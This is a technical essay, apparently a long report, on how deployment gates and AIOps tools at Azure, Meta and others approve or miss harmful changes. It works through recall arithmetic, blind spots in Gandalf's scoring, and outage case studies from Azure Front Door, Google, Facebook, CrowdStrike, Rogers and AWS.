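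A year later, Xu's slides gave no precision or recall figures for Brain. The reported reduction in time to mitigate (the time until the harm to customers ends) was 45%, down from 72%. At those rates, an incident that used to take 100 minutes would take 55 rather than 28. The reduction may be smaller because Brain expanded to services where it helps less, or because Microsoft changed the baseline. The reductions in notification time and incident noise were the same in both years, so Microsoft may have reused those figures without measuring them again. Xu also lists a 68% reduction in "time to outage" without defining the term, which probably means the time taken to declare an outage.

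Chen reports that the percentage of automatic communications rose by 100%, which would mean it doubled. Kubba had already put that percentage above 50% in 2020. A percentage above 50% cannot double, so Chen must have used an earlier baseline or a different measure.

In July 2026, Microsoft wrote that Brain's precision "has improved significantly" on services where its resource-health evaluation is in production. Microsoft also found that automatic outage notices were faster than those people issued, but the outages in the two groups may differ. Brain probably handles clear faults in well-monitored services while people handle ambiguous ones, which would take longer to announce in any case. A fairer comparison would cover similar outages, or measure the delay for every outage before and after a service joined Brain.

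*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a research survey, describes a related problem. A system can appear more accurate if it attempts only easy incidents and leaves the rest to people. The survey therefore recommends publishing both the number of cases a system could have handled and the number it attempted. Microsoft's claims cover "in-scope" incidents and outages integrated with Brain, but the company has not published how many fall outside those groups.

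### Meta's false alarms

Meta's evidence is more detailed. KL and colleagues report that a program to improve health checks reduced the company-wide false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in one year. Two senior engineers tested the automatic labels behind these figures by classifying 500 randomly chosen failures, and found that the labels underreported false positives by 0.5%.

Meta seems to use "false positive rate" to mean the share of failing verdicts that were wrong, since that is what the two engineers could check. In statistics, the term usually means the share of harmless changes that a gate stops. Under Meta's apparent definition, precision rose from 87.9% to 97.3%, and false alarms fell from about one in 8 failing verdicts to one in 37. A rate of 2.7% is about 14 of the 500 failures. If the 0.5% is in percentage points, the engineers disagreed with the automatic labels by only two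 or three cases overall.

This is good evidence that a smaller proportion of the alarms Meta's engineers deal with are now false. It does not show whether SHC still catches as many harmful changes, because the sample includes only failures and leaves out every change that passed.

Suppose SHC failed 1,000 changes in the first year, 879 rightly and 121 wrongly. The next year brings the same number of harmful changes, but engineers have loosened the thresholds, and SHC fails only 514 changes, 500 rightly and 14 wrongly. The false positive rate falls from 12.1% to 2.7%, as Meta reported. Reviewers checking the failed changes would confirm this drop, but they would not find the 379 additional harmful changes that now pass.

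These counts are invented, and KL and colleagues warn against loosening checks in this way. Meta also estimates recall for each check, and its 30-day replays of new checks include known incidents. But the paper gives no overall recall, before or after the program, and the replays cannot include incidents that nobody recognized. To find those, reviewers would have to examine some of the changes that passed, which is a much larger task than checking failures.

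### How many harmful changes still pass?

The following example shows the size of that task. It assumes 300 changes a day, which is about the number of rollouts at Azure in 2018, or 109,500 a year. It also assumes that 2% are harmful. This is a guess, but it is not far from the roughly 3% that Gandalf's control-plane counts imply (39 real problems in 1,200 deployments). With a recall of 95%:

harmful changes = 109,500 × 2% = 2,190 a year

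false passes = 2,190 × 5% = about 110 a year

The gate approves about 107,000 changes a year, of which about 110, or 1 in 1,000, are harmful. An engineer who relies on an approval will almost always be right, but a harmful change still gets through about every three days. Many of the 110 would do little damage, but the calculation does not show which ones.

The table gives the number of false passes a year under other assumptions.

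| Share of changes that are harmful | Recall of 80% | Recall of 95% | Recall of 99.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 219 | 55 | 2 |
| 2% | 438 | 110 | 4 |
| 5% | 1,095 | 274 | 11 |

At this volume and a harm rate of 2%, Gandalf would let about 4 harmful changes through in a year if its control-plane recall is 99.8%, but about 112 if it is 94.9%.

Azure's volume has probably grown a lot. Xu's slides give a figure of more than 15,000 updates a day but don't define an update. Under the same assumptions, about 15 harmful updates would pass every day. Those assumptions may not hold, since one rollout could include many updates and each update might be less likely to do harm. But a gate with a fixed recall will miss more harmful changes as their number grows.

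The example also shows why a review like Meta's would reveal little if it sampled approvals. If 1 approval in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 500 has about a 60% chance of containing no harmful changes. Reviewers would need to examine about 10,000 approvals to expect to find ten harmful ones. They could find more by concentrating on approvals followed by customer complaints or a sudden fix, but they would then need to correct for that selection when estimating recall.

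### Outages that never happened

When a gate stops a harmful change, no one can see how much harm the change would have done. Engineers can often confirm that the gate was right by finding the defect in the code, but they cannot observe whether the fault would have stayed in a few clusters or taken down a region. Without the gate, a watchdog or an engineer might still have stopped the rollout an hour later.

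Every claim about prevented outages lacks evidence of what would have happened without the system. KL and colleagues report that SHC avoids substantial losses by preventing many serious incidents each year, caused by defects that passed all the earlier tests. They do not publish the number of incidents or explain how they estimated the losses. Li and colleagues do not estimate how many of Gandalf's 155 catches would have become outages.

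The most direct test would be to turn the gate off for a random selection of rollouts and compare the results, but this would knowingly expose customers to harm. A provider could instead compare services that adopted the gate early with similar ones that adopted it late. This is less reliable, because early adopters may differ from late ones, but it would be better than comparing one service with its own past. Li and colleagues describe no such comparison for Gandalf.

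Operators can also test a new gate in shadow mode, where it evaluates live rollouts but nobody acts on its verdicts. The existing safeguards stay in place, and engineers can later see which faults the new gate would have caught earlier. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* ranks shadow mode above replays of old data and tests in an isolated environment, and below small, reversible actions in production. According to the survey, developers should not claim more for a system than its most realistic test supports. For example, Meta's 30-day replays test a check on real measurements, but they have the benefit of hindsight and don't show how the check would change a live rollout.

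Engineers can estimate recall by introducing faults on purpose and counting how many the gate catches, as *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* recommends for tests. Azure already injects faults in its canary regions, so it could probably estimate Gandalf's recall this way. The estimate would apply only to faults like the injected ones, which may be simpler than natural faults.

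Microsoft's Narya is the one system the survey identifies as having direct evidence of better results in production. It predicts which servers are likely to fail and takes preventive action, such as moving customers' virtual machines to healthy servers with only a few seconds' interruption. Its developers compared outcomes over fifteen months. Narya's actions are limited, and its developers could measure the results automatically. A deployment gate is harder to evaluate this way, because severe outages are rare and each bad rollout is different.

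### Tests by outside researchers

No outside group appears to have published a test of Gandalf, Brain or SHC. Independent research has examined other AIOps systems and the benchmarks used to compare them.

The survey audits 22 operations systems that use language models and finds that none has had its effect on production outcomes measured. Twelve have a reported deployment or user study, but most of these twelve advise engineers or investigate faults. Only two of the 22, Nissist and STRATUS, can act on a live system by themselves. The evidence for Nissist is a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, and the evidence for STRATUS is benchmark tests.

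Stricter scoring also reduces the apparent accuracy of automated diagnosis. The survey reports that on OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark of 500 injected faults, systems named the correct service in 76.0% of cases, traced a verified path from cause to symptom in 61.5%, and found the complete set of causes in 20.7%. An engineer could still start from the correct service, but an automated repair based on an incomplete diagnosis could leave part of the fault in place.

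Research on anomaly detection has a longer-standing problem with scoring. For years, researchers commonly used point adjustment, which gives a detector credit for a whole period of abnormal behavior if it flags any moment within that period.

Suppose a series has 10,000 measurements, including one abnormal period of 500, and a detector flags 100 measurements at random. About 5 will fall within the abnormal period and 95 outside it. Without adjustment, precision is 5% and recall is 1%. With point adjustment, all 500 abnormal measurements count as detected, so recall becomes 100% and precision becomes 500 ÷ 595, or 84%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rises from about 0.02 to 0.91, even though the detector is still flagging at random.

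*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) reproduced this effect with random detectors, which scored 0.89 under point adjustment on artificial data. It then tested the measures that replaced point adjustment, mainly on 250 series from a public archive. In a single run, a random detector rarely came close to the best of six real detectors, so the replacements had fixed the original problem.

But some of these measures failed when Lyu ran several random detectors and reported only the best result. With one popular measure, affiliation-F1, the best of three random attempts reached 90% of the top real detector's score on a quarter of the series, and the best of 41 did so on 98%. With measures based on the trade-off between precision and recall, the best of 41 did so on only about 8%, because abnormal points were so rare that random guessing could not achieve high precision. Lyu recommends these precision-recall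 measures and asks researchers to disclose how many runs they made.

The test data has faults too. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) lists wrong labels, trivially easy anomalies and unrealistic numbers of anomalies among the problems in common datasets. Two of these datasets, SMD and NAB, include measurements from servers. In *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025) found that a trivial method that detects only extreme values is competitive with advanced deep learning on current benchmarks. They conclude that the benchmarks do not reflect the variety of real uses, so operators cannot rely on them to choose a method.

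Gandalf's and Meta's published figures come from production, so these criticisms do not apply to them directly. Brain's figures could have a similar weakness, depending on how Microsoft scored detections. If any alert during an outage counts as a detection, an alert in the last five minutes of a six-hour outage would count as much as one at the start.

According to the survey, production datasets overrepresent incidents that somebody detected and documented, so even a carefully calculated recall will tend to be too high.

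## How can a harmful change look healthy?

A gate can work as designed and still approve a harmful change if the telemetry is misleading. Li and colleagues explain three of Gandalf's mistakes, and all three are of this kind.

Two of them are the problems that Gandalf missed in the control plane. In one case, the logs were incomplete. Gandalf counts faults recorded in the logs, so an unlogged fault does not affect its verdict. Li and colleagues do not explain why the logs were incomplete, but a harmful change can itself prevent faults from being logged, for example by crashing the program that writes the log.

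In the other case, the faulty component reported generic timeouts instead of specific errors. Cloud services constantly produce timeouts for reasons unrelated to any rollout, so the new ones were probably grouped under a fault signature that already had a high forecast. Teams can also give timeouts less weight, which would have made these even harder to detect.

Gandalf's third mistake was to identify a customer's later operating-system update as the cause, instead of the agent update that had deleted the folder.

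Gandalf's scoring makes this mistake likely. Suppose ten nodes fail within an hour of the operating-system update and five days after the agent update, with no vetoes against either. The operating-system update gets ten votes in each of the four time windows and scores 15 × ln(11), or about 36. The agent update gets votes only in the last window and scores about 2.4, even before Gandalf reduces the score for age.

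A wrong attribution like this can be both a false stop and a false pass, because it halts the harmless update and lets the harmful one continue. Halting the operating-system update would also prevent further faults, so engineers could easily take this as proof that Gandalf was right.

### Blind spots in Gandalf's formulas

Judging from its published formulas, Gandalf could miss a harmful change in two more ways, though Li and colleagues report no cases of either.

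The first concerns a change that harms machines it has not reached. Suppose an update goes to 10 nodes that run a shared service. Those nodes begin to fail, along with 40 others that depend on them. Only 10 of the 50 faulty nodes received the update, so its spatial score is 0.2, below the threshold of 0.8, and Gandalf would rule it out as the cause. The score would pass the threshold only after the update had reached 40 of the 50 faulty nodes, and by then a staged rollout would have lost much of its value.

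Gandalf does catch some harm that spreads between services, since broken interfaces were among the problems it caught most often. One reason may be that its records can list a cluster or region as the location instead of a node. If Gandalf matched faults to changes by cluster, it might count the 40 dependent nodes as having received the update.

Unrelated faults can also lower the spatial score. If a change causes timeouts on 40 nodes while 15 others time out for different reasons, the score is 40 ÷ 55, or 0.73, and Gandalf drops the change as a suspect. With a stricter threshold of 0.9, five unrelated timeouts would be enough to rule it out. This may be how the generic timeouts caused Gandalf's error.

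The second blind spot is a change that worsens an already common fault. A time window contributes only if it has more than twice as many votes as vetoes. The vetoes always cover 72 hours, but the two most heavily weighted windows are much shorter. If the fault occurred at a steady rate before the change, its rate must rise by the following amounts before each window contributes.

| Time since deployment | Weight | Rise needed |
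|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 8 | More than 144 times |
| Up to 24 hours | 4 | More than 6 times |
| Up to 72 hours | 2 | More than 2 times |

Suppose a fault occurs once an hour across all the nodes, and a change raises this to three times an hour. After 72 hours, the change has caused 144 extra faults and has a temporal score of about 2. A change that caused 144 faults of a new type over the same period would score about 39. Gandalf could still identify the first change if no other change scored higher, but almost any other recent change with a few votes would outrank it.

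This calculation assumes that ordinary background faults count as vetoes, which the paper implies but does not state. In Li and colleagues' test, removing the vetoes left recall unchanged, which suggests that the problem was uncommon. But the test could include only harmful rollouts that somebody had recognized, and changes that slightly worsen a familiar fault are among the hardest to recognize.

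### Faults that appear after the bake time

A gate can judge a change only by what has happened so far. In one Azure case, Gandalf detected a fault more than 32 hours after the deployment. The faults had accumulated slowly, with no sudden jump in the number of faulty nodes.

Some harm appears late because the damage builds gradually. Suppose a new version of a program has a memory leak, which means it doesn't release memory it no longer needs. It loses 50 megabytes an hour on servers with 4,000 megabytes to spare, so the first servers run out after 80 hours. If the bake time is 24 hours at each stage, the change passes the canary, the pilot and the lightly loaded region, and is eight hours into the heavier region when the first canary server fails. Restarting the program frees the memory, so routine restarts can hide the defect for much longer.

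Li and colleagues report that latent faults usually appear only under particular customer workloads, such as opening a certain directory or turning on a system service. If customers perform an operation once a month, it has about a 1 in 30 chance of falling within a given 24-hour bake time. A longer bake time makes the fault more likely to appear before the change is approved, but engineers can often do better by running the rare operation themselves during the canary.

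### Faults confined to one region or type of hardware

A fault can also appear early but in only a few places. According to Li and colleagues, release managers typically assume that a change is sound once it has passed the pilot regions. Faults that Gandalf finds after that usually occur because the change is incompatible with one region's settings, so a review of the new code might not reveal them.

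A fault on one type of hardware can barely change the average error rate. Suppose 1% of requests go to servers of a certain model, and a change raises their error rate from 0.1% to 5%. The error rate across all the changed servers rises only to about 0.15%. At 100 requests a second, the canary test described earlier takes about 13 minutes to detect that increase. A test on that model alone needs only about 160 requests, which arrive in less than three minutes at the model's share of one request a second.

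Once Gandalf has detected a fault, its web pages can help engineers see whether the fault occurs only on machines with a particular attribute, such as a hardware model. Testing every model and region separately would help detect faults, but each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Gray failure

In a gray failure, a component's monitors report that it is healthy while the people or programs using it get errors. For example, a server might pass regular checks that it is running but read from its disk so slowly that customers' requests fail. Huang, Guo and colleagues described the problem in *Gray Failure* (2017), and three of them later worked on Gandalf.

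Li and colleagues list gray failures among the ambient faults that occur all the time in a large cloud. Gandalf has to discount such faults to avoid false alarms, so a gray failure caused by a change may look like just another ambient fault.

One remedy is to collect evidence of a component's failures from the programs that call it. Panorama, a system that Huang and colleagues published in 2018, does this by adding monitoring code to those programs. Li and colleagues object that Panorama cannot determine whether a rollout caused a failure, or which rollout did. A deployment gate that used Panorama would therefore still need a way to link the failures it records to rollouts.

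Another remedy is to make health checks test more of what users need. The Azure incidents of September 29 and 30, 2026, show why this is difficult. Both involved ordinary health checks, and Microsoft attributes neither to machine learning.

On September 30, the check on network gateways passed them too early. Microsoft plans to make the check wait until a gateway has restored its configuration and routes before passing it, and expects to finish this change in March 2027.

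On September 29, an overly strict health check in Sweden Central required each running copy of a backend service to connect to a database. When a surge in traffic used up the available network connections, the copies failed the check and automation restarted them, leaving fewer copies to handle the traffic. The database itself was healthy. Microsoft removed the database connection from the check at 15:40 UTC, and service recovered 18 minutes later.

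Microsoft therefore loosened the check that triggered restarts and tightened the one that let updates continue. Restarting a program cannot repair its connection to an overloaded network, so a check that triggers restarts should not depend on that connection. A check that lets an update continue should test whatever customers need, including connections to other services.

### Drift

Drift is the loss of a check's accuracy as the service it monitors changes. Azure's engineers keep adding and changing components, so new kinds of fault appear and old ones become more or less common. Li and colleagues tested the custom weights and found that Gandalf's general method was not enough by itself, and that engineers had to keep supplying knowledge about new faults.

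Automatic updates create a different risk, because a check can come to treat harm as normal. Gandalf forecasts each fault from the previous 30 days, including any trend. Suppose a fault normally occurs 1,000 times an hour with a standard deviation of 50, and a count is an anomaly only if it differs from the forecast by more than four standard deviations, or 200. If a change makes the fault 1% more common each day, the first day adds only about 10 faults an hour, and later forecasts begin to include the rise. After 90 days the fault would be about 2.4 times as common, possibly without one anomaly. This too is an inference from the method.

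Comparison with a control group has a similar weakness, because the control group usually runs the previous version. Suppose a gate allows each release to be up to 1% slower than the last, and 50 releases in a row are each 0.9% slower. All 50 pass, but the service ends up 56% slower. A fixed limit on delay would eventually stop this, unless engineers raised it each time the service came close.

A model trained on old data misses new kinds of fault, but constant retraining can lead it to treat harm as normal. Engineers can reduce this risk by excluding known incidents from the training data and keeping an older baseline for comparison, though neither precaution helps much with harm that nobody has noticed.

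### Muted signals

Engineers sometimes deliberately stop a gate from catching a fault. KL and colleagues report that at Meta, when a check fires often and nobody maintains it, its owners soon demote it, and it no longer protects the service. Demoting the check can be reasonable, but the next real fault of the type it detects will go unnoticed.

When Azure engineers roll out a new host operating system, they can give server restarts a weight of zero in Gandalf because some restarts are expected. But if a defect in the new system made servers restart repeatedly, Gandalf would ignore those restarts too. It might still detect the defect through other signals, such as operating-system crashes. A more precise rule would allow one restart per server and count any others.

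A low weight can have nearly the same effect as a weight of zero. If Gandalf multiplies the number of faults by the weight, 100 timeouts with a weight of 0.01 count as one ordinary fault. Li and colleagues don't say where the weight enters the calculation, so the real effect may differ.

Developers sometimes use scripts to change many weights at once, such as those of every signature whose name begins with "AllocationFailure". This saves work, but a group of mostly harmless faults may include a rare serious one. A typical team customizes only 5 to 10 weights, few enough to review regularly. The team could restore the default whenever the reason for a low weight no longer applied.

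### The Azure Front Door outage of October 29, 2025

Azure Front Door carries internet traffic to customers' applications and many of Microsoft's own services through more than 210 sites worldwide. On October 29, 2025, a harmful configuration passed every health check and reached all of these sites before the servers began to crash. In *Azure Front Door*, three Microsoft managers explain why the checks missed the problem (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025). They describe checks based on error and delay thresholds and do not mention machine learning in the deployment gate.

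Microsoft released changes to Azure Front Door at different speeds depending on their type. New versions of its software took two to three weeks to roll out. Daily security data, such as lists of malicious addresses, had a bake time of more than 12 hours. Customers' changes to their own settings went worldwide in 5 to 10 minutes, which is normal in the industry because customers expect a new routing or firewall rule to take effect quickly.

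A protection system called ConfigShield sent each of these customer changes through a pre-canary stage, a canary and then larger groups of servers. A change could continue only if errors and delays stayed within strict limits, and each check also covered the previous stage. After a successful rollout, ConfigShield saved the configuration as the "last known good" version, to restore if a later change had to be undone.

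On October 29, a sequence of customer changes passed through two versions of the control plane, which translates customers' settings into instructions for the servers. The result was incompatible with the servers' software. *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025), a notice in which Cambrionix, an affected customer, summarizes Microsoft's review, describes the customer changes as valid.

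On each server, a master process loaded the new configuration and passed it to the worker processes that handle traffic. The workers began using it, and the server reported success to the deployment system. Only after that report, the master began a separate background task to release the memory holding the old configuration. The cleanup used reference counting, which tracks how many parts of a program still use a piece of data. A latent defect in the counting crashed the master during this cleanup.

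Tiwari and colleagues confirm that the health checks passed because the failure came later. The servers were working normally during each check, so the low error rates were accurate but gave no information about the cleanup. Repeating the check on earlier stages did not help because the crashes came after the worldwide rollout. A bake time longer than the delay before the crashes would have exposed the fault in the canary, but Microsoft has not published how long that delay was.

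InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025) quotes Microsoft's first review, which instead attributed the outage to an "inadvertent" configuration change and a software defect that let deployments bypass the safety checks. The later account is more convincing because it identifies the exact step that failed, and Microsoft's main repair addresses that step by making servers finish processing a configuration before they report success. The early review may have loosely described the same defect. Both accounts come from Microsoft, and outsiders cannot inspect ConfigShield's records.

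*Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company owned by Cisco, confirms the pattern of the failure with outside measurements. It reports failures scattered around the world, with working sites close to failing ones. Power cuts and broken cables usually affect everything in one area, so this pattern pointed to a configuration that all the sites shared. It also meant that customers could not avoid the fault by moving to another region behind Azure Front Door.

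The table combines times from Cambrionix, ThousandEyes and InfoQ.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:41 | Customers begin to have connection problems |
| 15:45 | ThousandEyes detects failures worldwide |
| 17:26 | Microsoft moves the Azure portal off Azure Front Door so that administrators can use it |
| 17:30 | Microsoft blocks further configuration changes |
| 17:40 | Microsoft begins to deploy a "last known good" configuration |
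| 18:45 | Engineers begin recovering servers manually and moving traffic back |
| 00:05 | Microsoft confirms that the outage is over |

ThousandEyes puts the start of the rollback earlier, at about 16:00. The false pass also made recovery harder. Because the rollout appeared to succeed, ConfigShield had replaced its "last known good" version with the harmful one. Engineers presumably had to find an older copy, and Microsoft has since made it possible to restore any earlier version with one click.

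The servers were also slow to restart. Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Azure Front Door*, explain that when the master process crashed, its server stopped handling all traffic. A server could normally restart in about an hour using a local store of already translated configurations. Another defect marked this store as invalid, so the servers had to translate hundreds of thousands of customers' configurations again, which took about 4.5 hours. Meanwhile, the remaining servers received the diverted traffic, and many slowed down or returned errors.

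Microsoft blocked customers' configuration changes until November 5 while it added safeguards. It fixed the defects, added stages and lengthened the bake times. Servers now process each configuration completely before reporting success, and Microsoft expects to detect any fault from incompatible instructions within 10 seconds at every stage. If the master process crashes anyway, the workers continue to serve customers with the previous configuration.

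Each server also runs a new process, Food Taster, that loads every configuration before the master does. It handles no customer traffic, so a crash there does no harm. In a drill in January 2026, engineers supplied a deliberately faulty configuration. Food Taster crashed as intended, the update stopped within about five seconds, and customer traffic was unaffected.

The drill shows that the new process can catch the kind of fault Microsoft designed it for. But the process receives no customer traffic, so it cannot reveal a defect that only certain customer requests trigger. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that some latent defects appear only with a particular combination of traffic and settings. Food Taster could also approve a configuration that loads correctly but sends requests to the wrong place. The staged rollout still has to catch these faults.

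The safeguards also slowed customers' changes. After the outage, a change took about 45 minutes to reach every site, instead of 5 to 10. By March 2026, Microsoft had reduced this to about 20 minutes and was aiming for 15 by the end of April. Even a 15-minute delay could harm a customer trying to block an attack with a new firewall rule.

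## How can the check itself fail or be skipped?

The gate for Azure Front Door worked as designed but still approved a harmful configuration. In other large outages, the check itself was defective, or the change reached production without going through a gate. In their accounts of these outages, operators and regulators don't blame a wrong verdict by a machine-learning model. However, two of the cases come close to AIOps. Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, used an algorithm to rate the risk of its changes, and one of Cloudflare's outages involved a data file for a machine-learning model.

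### A verdict that never reached the rollout

On April 11, 2016, virtual machines on Google Compute Engine lost inbound internet traffic in every region at once. Google (2016) reported two days later that its canary test had detected the fault before the rollout began.

Google directs traffic to its customers by announcing blocks of internet addresses to the rest of the internet from many sites. At 14:50 Pacific time, engineers removed one unused block. The management software detected that the removal had reached one configuration file but not yet a second. It should have kept the old configuration, but because of a bug it deleted every Compute Engine block from the new one and began to distribute the result.

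Google's system first installs a new configuration at a single site and tests whether the site still works. This canary step correctly found the configuration unsafe. But a second bug prevented the result from reaching the program that distributes configurations, so the program treated the configuration as valid and continued installing it at the other sites.

The staged rollout should have been another safeguard, since the last site received the configuration at 19:07, more than four hours after the engineers' change. But each time a site stopped announcing the addresses, Google's network redirected the traffic to the remaining sites, so customers' connections became slower instead of failing. A private-network service in one Asian region, which fewer sites announced, failed at 18:14. Engineers were still investigating it as a local problem 53 minutes later, when the last site dropped out.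 By 19:09, more than 95% of inbound traffic was gone. The engineers then reversed the latest network changes without waiting to find the cause, and traffic returned at 19:27.

Google concluded that a system designed to mask partial failures can defeat a progressive rollout. It planned at least 14 engineering changes and described three immediate ones: monitoring particular network paths, comparing the announced addresses before and after each change, and checking that every configuration contains specific Compute Engine blocks. These three changes don't repair the link between the canary and the distribution program, although Google wrote that there was no risk of a recurrence. The software involved all seems to have been ordinary configuration management.

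The distribution program apparently continued unless it received an objection. If it had required explicit approval, the same bug would have stopped the rollout. But then any fault in the canary, or in its link to the rollout, would also block harmless changes. Meta's engineers face the same choice when they decide what a health check should do when it has no data.

A warning can also reach people but have little effect. In October 2016, a configuration change to Google's load balancers, which spread requests across machines, led to an error rate of 2%, which rose to 45% about an hour later. The Register's *Google's crash canaries' muted chirping led to load balancer brownout* (2016) reports that Google blamed a software error and alerts that were too hard to interpret.

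### Validators with faults of their own

A validator inspects a change before it takes effect, so it does not need telemetry from machines that already have the change. On October 4, 2021, a tool of this kind failed at Facebook. Engineers were maintaining the backbone, the fiber-optic network that connects the company's datacenters. According to Facebook (2021), a command meant to assess the backbone's capacity instead cut all its connections. The company had an audit tool to block such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

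Facebook has not published the command or the bug. When Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked about the audit tool, a spokesman said the company had nothing to add. It is therefore unclear whether the tool wrongly classified the command as safe, or classified it as dangerous but failed to block it, as happened with Google's canary.

Another automatic check then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers translate names such as facebook.com into network addresses. If a server cannot reach the datacenters, the check treats this as a fault in the server's own connection, and the server stops advertising itself to the internet. This is sensible when one location has a broken link, because users can go to another. With the whole backbone down, every location failed the check and stopped advertising its DNS servers, so nobody could reach them even though they were still working.

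The failure also cut off engineers' remote access and many of their diagnostic tools, so they had to travel to the datacenters. 9to5Mac's *Facebook offers more details on Monday outage* reported that the outage lasted six hours, while ThousandEyes, measuring from outside, put it at more than seven. Facebook had rehearsed losing a whole region but had never rehearsed losing the backbone. It promised better testing, drills and resilience, but did not say how it would change the audit tool. Facebook does not mention machine learning in its account.

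CrowdStrike published a much fuller account of its July 19, 2024 outage. The company's Falcon program monitors computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike tests each new version of the program at length. The company also sends out data files with new patterns of behavior to look for, to respond quickly to new attacks.

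CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when the company introduced a new type of pattern. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. This did no harm at first because the patterns had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the program never read the missing value.

On July 19, CrowdStrike released two more sets of patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The validator compared both sets with the definition, which allowed 21 fields, and passed them. On customers' machines, the program tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

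The new patterns matched the definition, which did not match the program. CrowdStrike's other tests had also missed this mismatch, because the data file for its 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field of every pattern. The first patterns it released to customers had the same wildcard. CrowdStrike's preliminary review attributes the company's confidence in the July release to the tests before the first release in March, trust in the validator, and the success of the releases since then. Those tests and earlier releases had only shown that patterns worked when they did not use the 21st field.

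The data files also went out without a staged rollout. A canary would probably have exposed the defect quickly, because an affected machine crashed the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of event. The update crashed 8.5 million machines. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines that normally ran Falcon were online again.

CrowdStrike made several repairs:

- From July 27, its build software has checked that the program supplies as many values as the definition lists.
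- The program now checks the length of the list before it reads from it.
- The validator accepts only a wildcard in the 21st field of these patterns, and CrowdStrike planned a more general check by August 19.
- Every new set of patterns has its own test and a staged rollout with a canary and bake time. Customers can choose when and where to install it.

CrowdStrike describes the patterns as behavioral rules, separate from Falcon's machine-learning models. The validator and the code that crashed were ordinary software.

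### A risk rating lowered by past success

Some organizations rate a change's risk to decide how closely to examine it. If the rating is too low, a harmful change can go through without the checks that would have caught it.

Early on July 8, 2022, Rogers lost its wireless and wired networks across Canada. More than 12 million customers lost service, most of them for nearly a day, and many could not call emergency services. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) is an independent review of the outage for Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC.

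Rogers was in the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade to its core network. It had rated the first change "High" risk and later ones "Medium". Its algorithm lowered the risk rating of a change when earlier changes had succeeded, and it rated the sixth-phase change "Low". With that rating, staff did not need to test the change in a laboratory, get approval from more senior people or examine it more closely.

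The change, which staff made at 4:43 a.m., deleted a filter that limited how much routing information some routers sent to the core routers. Routers use this information to decide where to send traffic. The core routers had no limit on how much they would accept, and within two minutes they began to fail under the excess data. Rogers also audited the details of changes, but the audit failed to flag the error.

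Rogers' employees relied on the company's own network to communicate and to reach the routers. They took about 14 hours to identify the cause, partly because they had made several changes that night and first tried to undo the wrong one.

Xona Partners judge that a change of this type should count as high risk and go through a laboratory test. The statistical argument for the lower rating was also weak. After n successes and no failures, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is:

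highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After five successful phases, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Rogers would have needed 59 successes in a row to bring that limit below 5%. This calculation assumes that all the changes are alike, but each phase of an upgrade alters something different. Gandalf's designers avoided this problem by tracing faults without using a component's past record.

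Engineers also learn little from earlier successes about how much harm a failure would do. A change with a 1% chance of cutting off 12 million customers would cut off 120,000 on average, while one with a 20% chance of cutting off 1,000 would cut off 200 on average. The first is far more dangerous, even though it succeeds 99% of the time.

Rogers has since adopted a new algorithm that would have rated the change "High", because it puts changes of this kind in a "restricted" class with stricter audits and approvals. A change's rating can now be lowered by laboratory testing, and these tests are better evidence than past success because they concern the change itself. Xona Partners consider the new algorithm more comprehensive but also complex, and write that how well it works will only become clear in practice.

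Rogers also limited the routing data that its core routers accept, built a separate network for managing its equipment, and began to separate its wireless and wired cores. In July 2024, the regulator wrote in *Telecom* (CRTC, 2024) that Rogers had confirmed that all the measures were in place, although Xona Partners describe the separation of the cores as unfinished.

Xona Partners do not describe the old algorithm as machine learning, but a model that learns from the results of past changes could make the same mistake, especially if its data includes many routine successes and few disasters.

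### A check that was out of date

On October 19, 2025, a check at Amazon Web Services (AWS) gave a correct result, but it was out of date by the time the system acted on it. The resulting outage began in the Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs that keep DynamoDB's DNS records up to date. The Planner regularly writes a plan that assigns traffic to the available load balancers. The Enactor applies the plan to each of the service's addresses. Three copies of the Enactor run in separate parts of the region so that a local failure cannot stop the updates.

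Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use. This normally works because the Enactor finishes quickly. On October 19, one Enactor had unusually long delays. The table shows what happened next, using invented plan numbers.

| Step | Delayed Enactor | Other Enactor | Plan in use at the main address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99 | | 99 |
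| 2 | Keeps retrying its updates | Applies plan 140 to every address | 140 |
| 3 | Applies plan 100 without a new check | Begins deleting old plans | 100 |
| 4 | | Deletes plan 100 because it is much older than plan 140 | None |

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. The main address no longer resolved, so from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time no customer or AWS service could open a new connection through it. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand. They restored all the DNS information by 2:25 a.m.

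The system had a lock to stop two Enactors from changing the same address at once. Craig Howard, an engineer on DynamoDB, explained the lock in a talk, and Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* provides a machine-made transcript. Each update first confirms that the Enactor still holds the lock, and the whole update fails if the lock has changed. But holding the lock did not show that the plan was still the newest. AWS could presumably have compared the plans in the same all-or-nothing update, so that an old plan would fail when an Enactor tried to apply it. The transcript's summary describes three Enactors in the race, whereas AWS's written account describes two.

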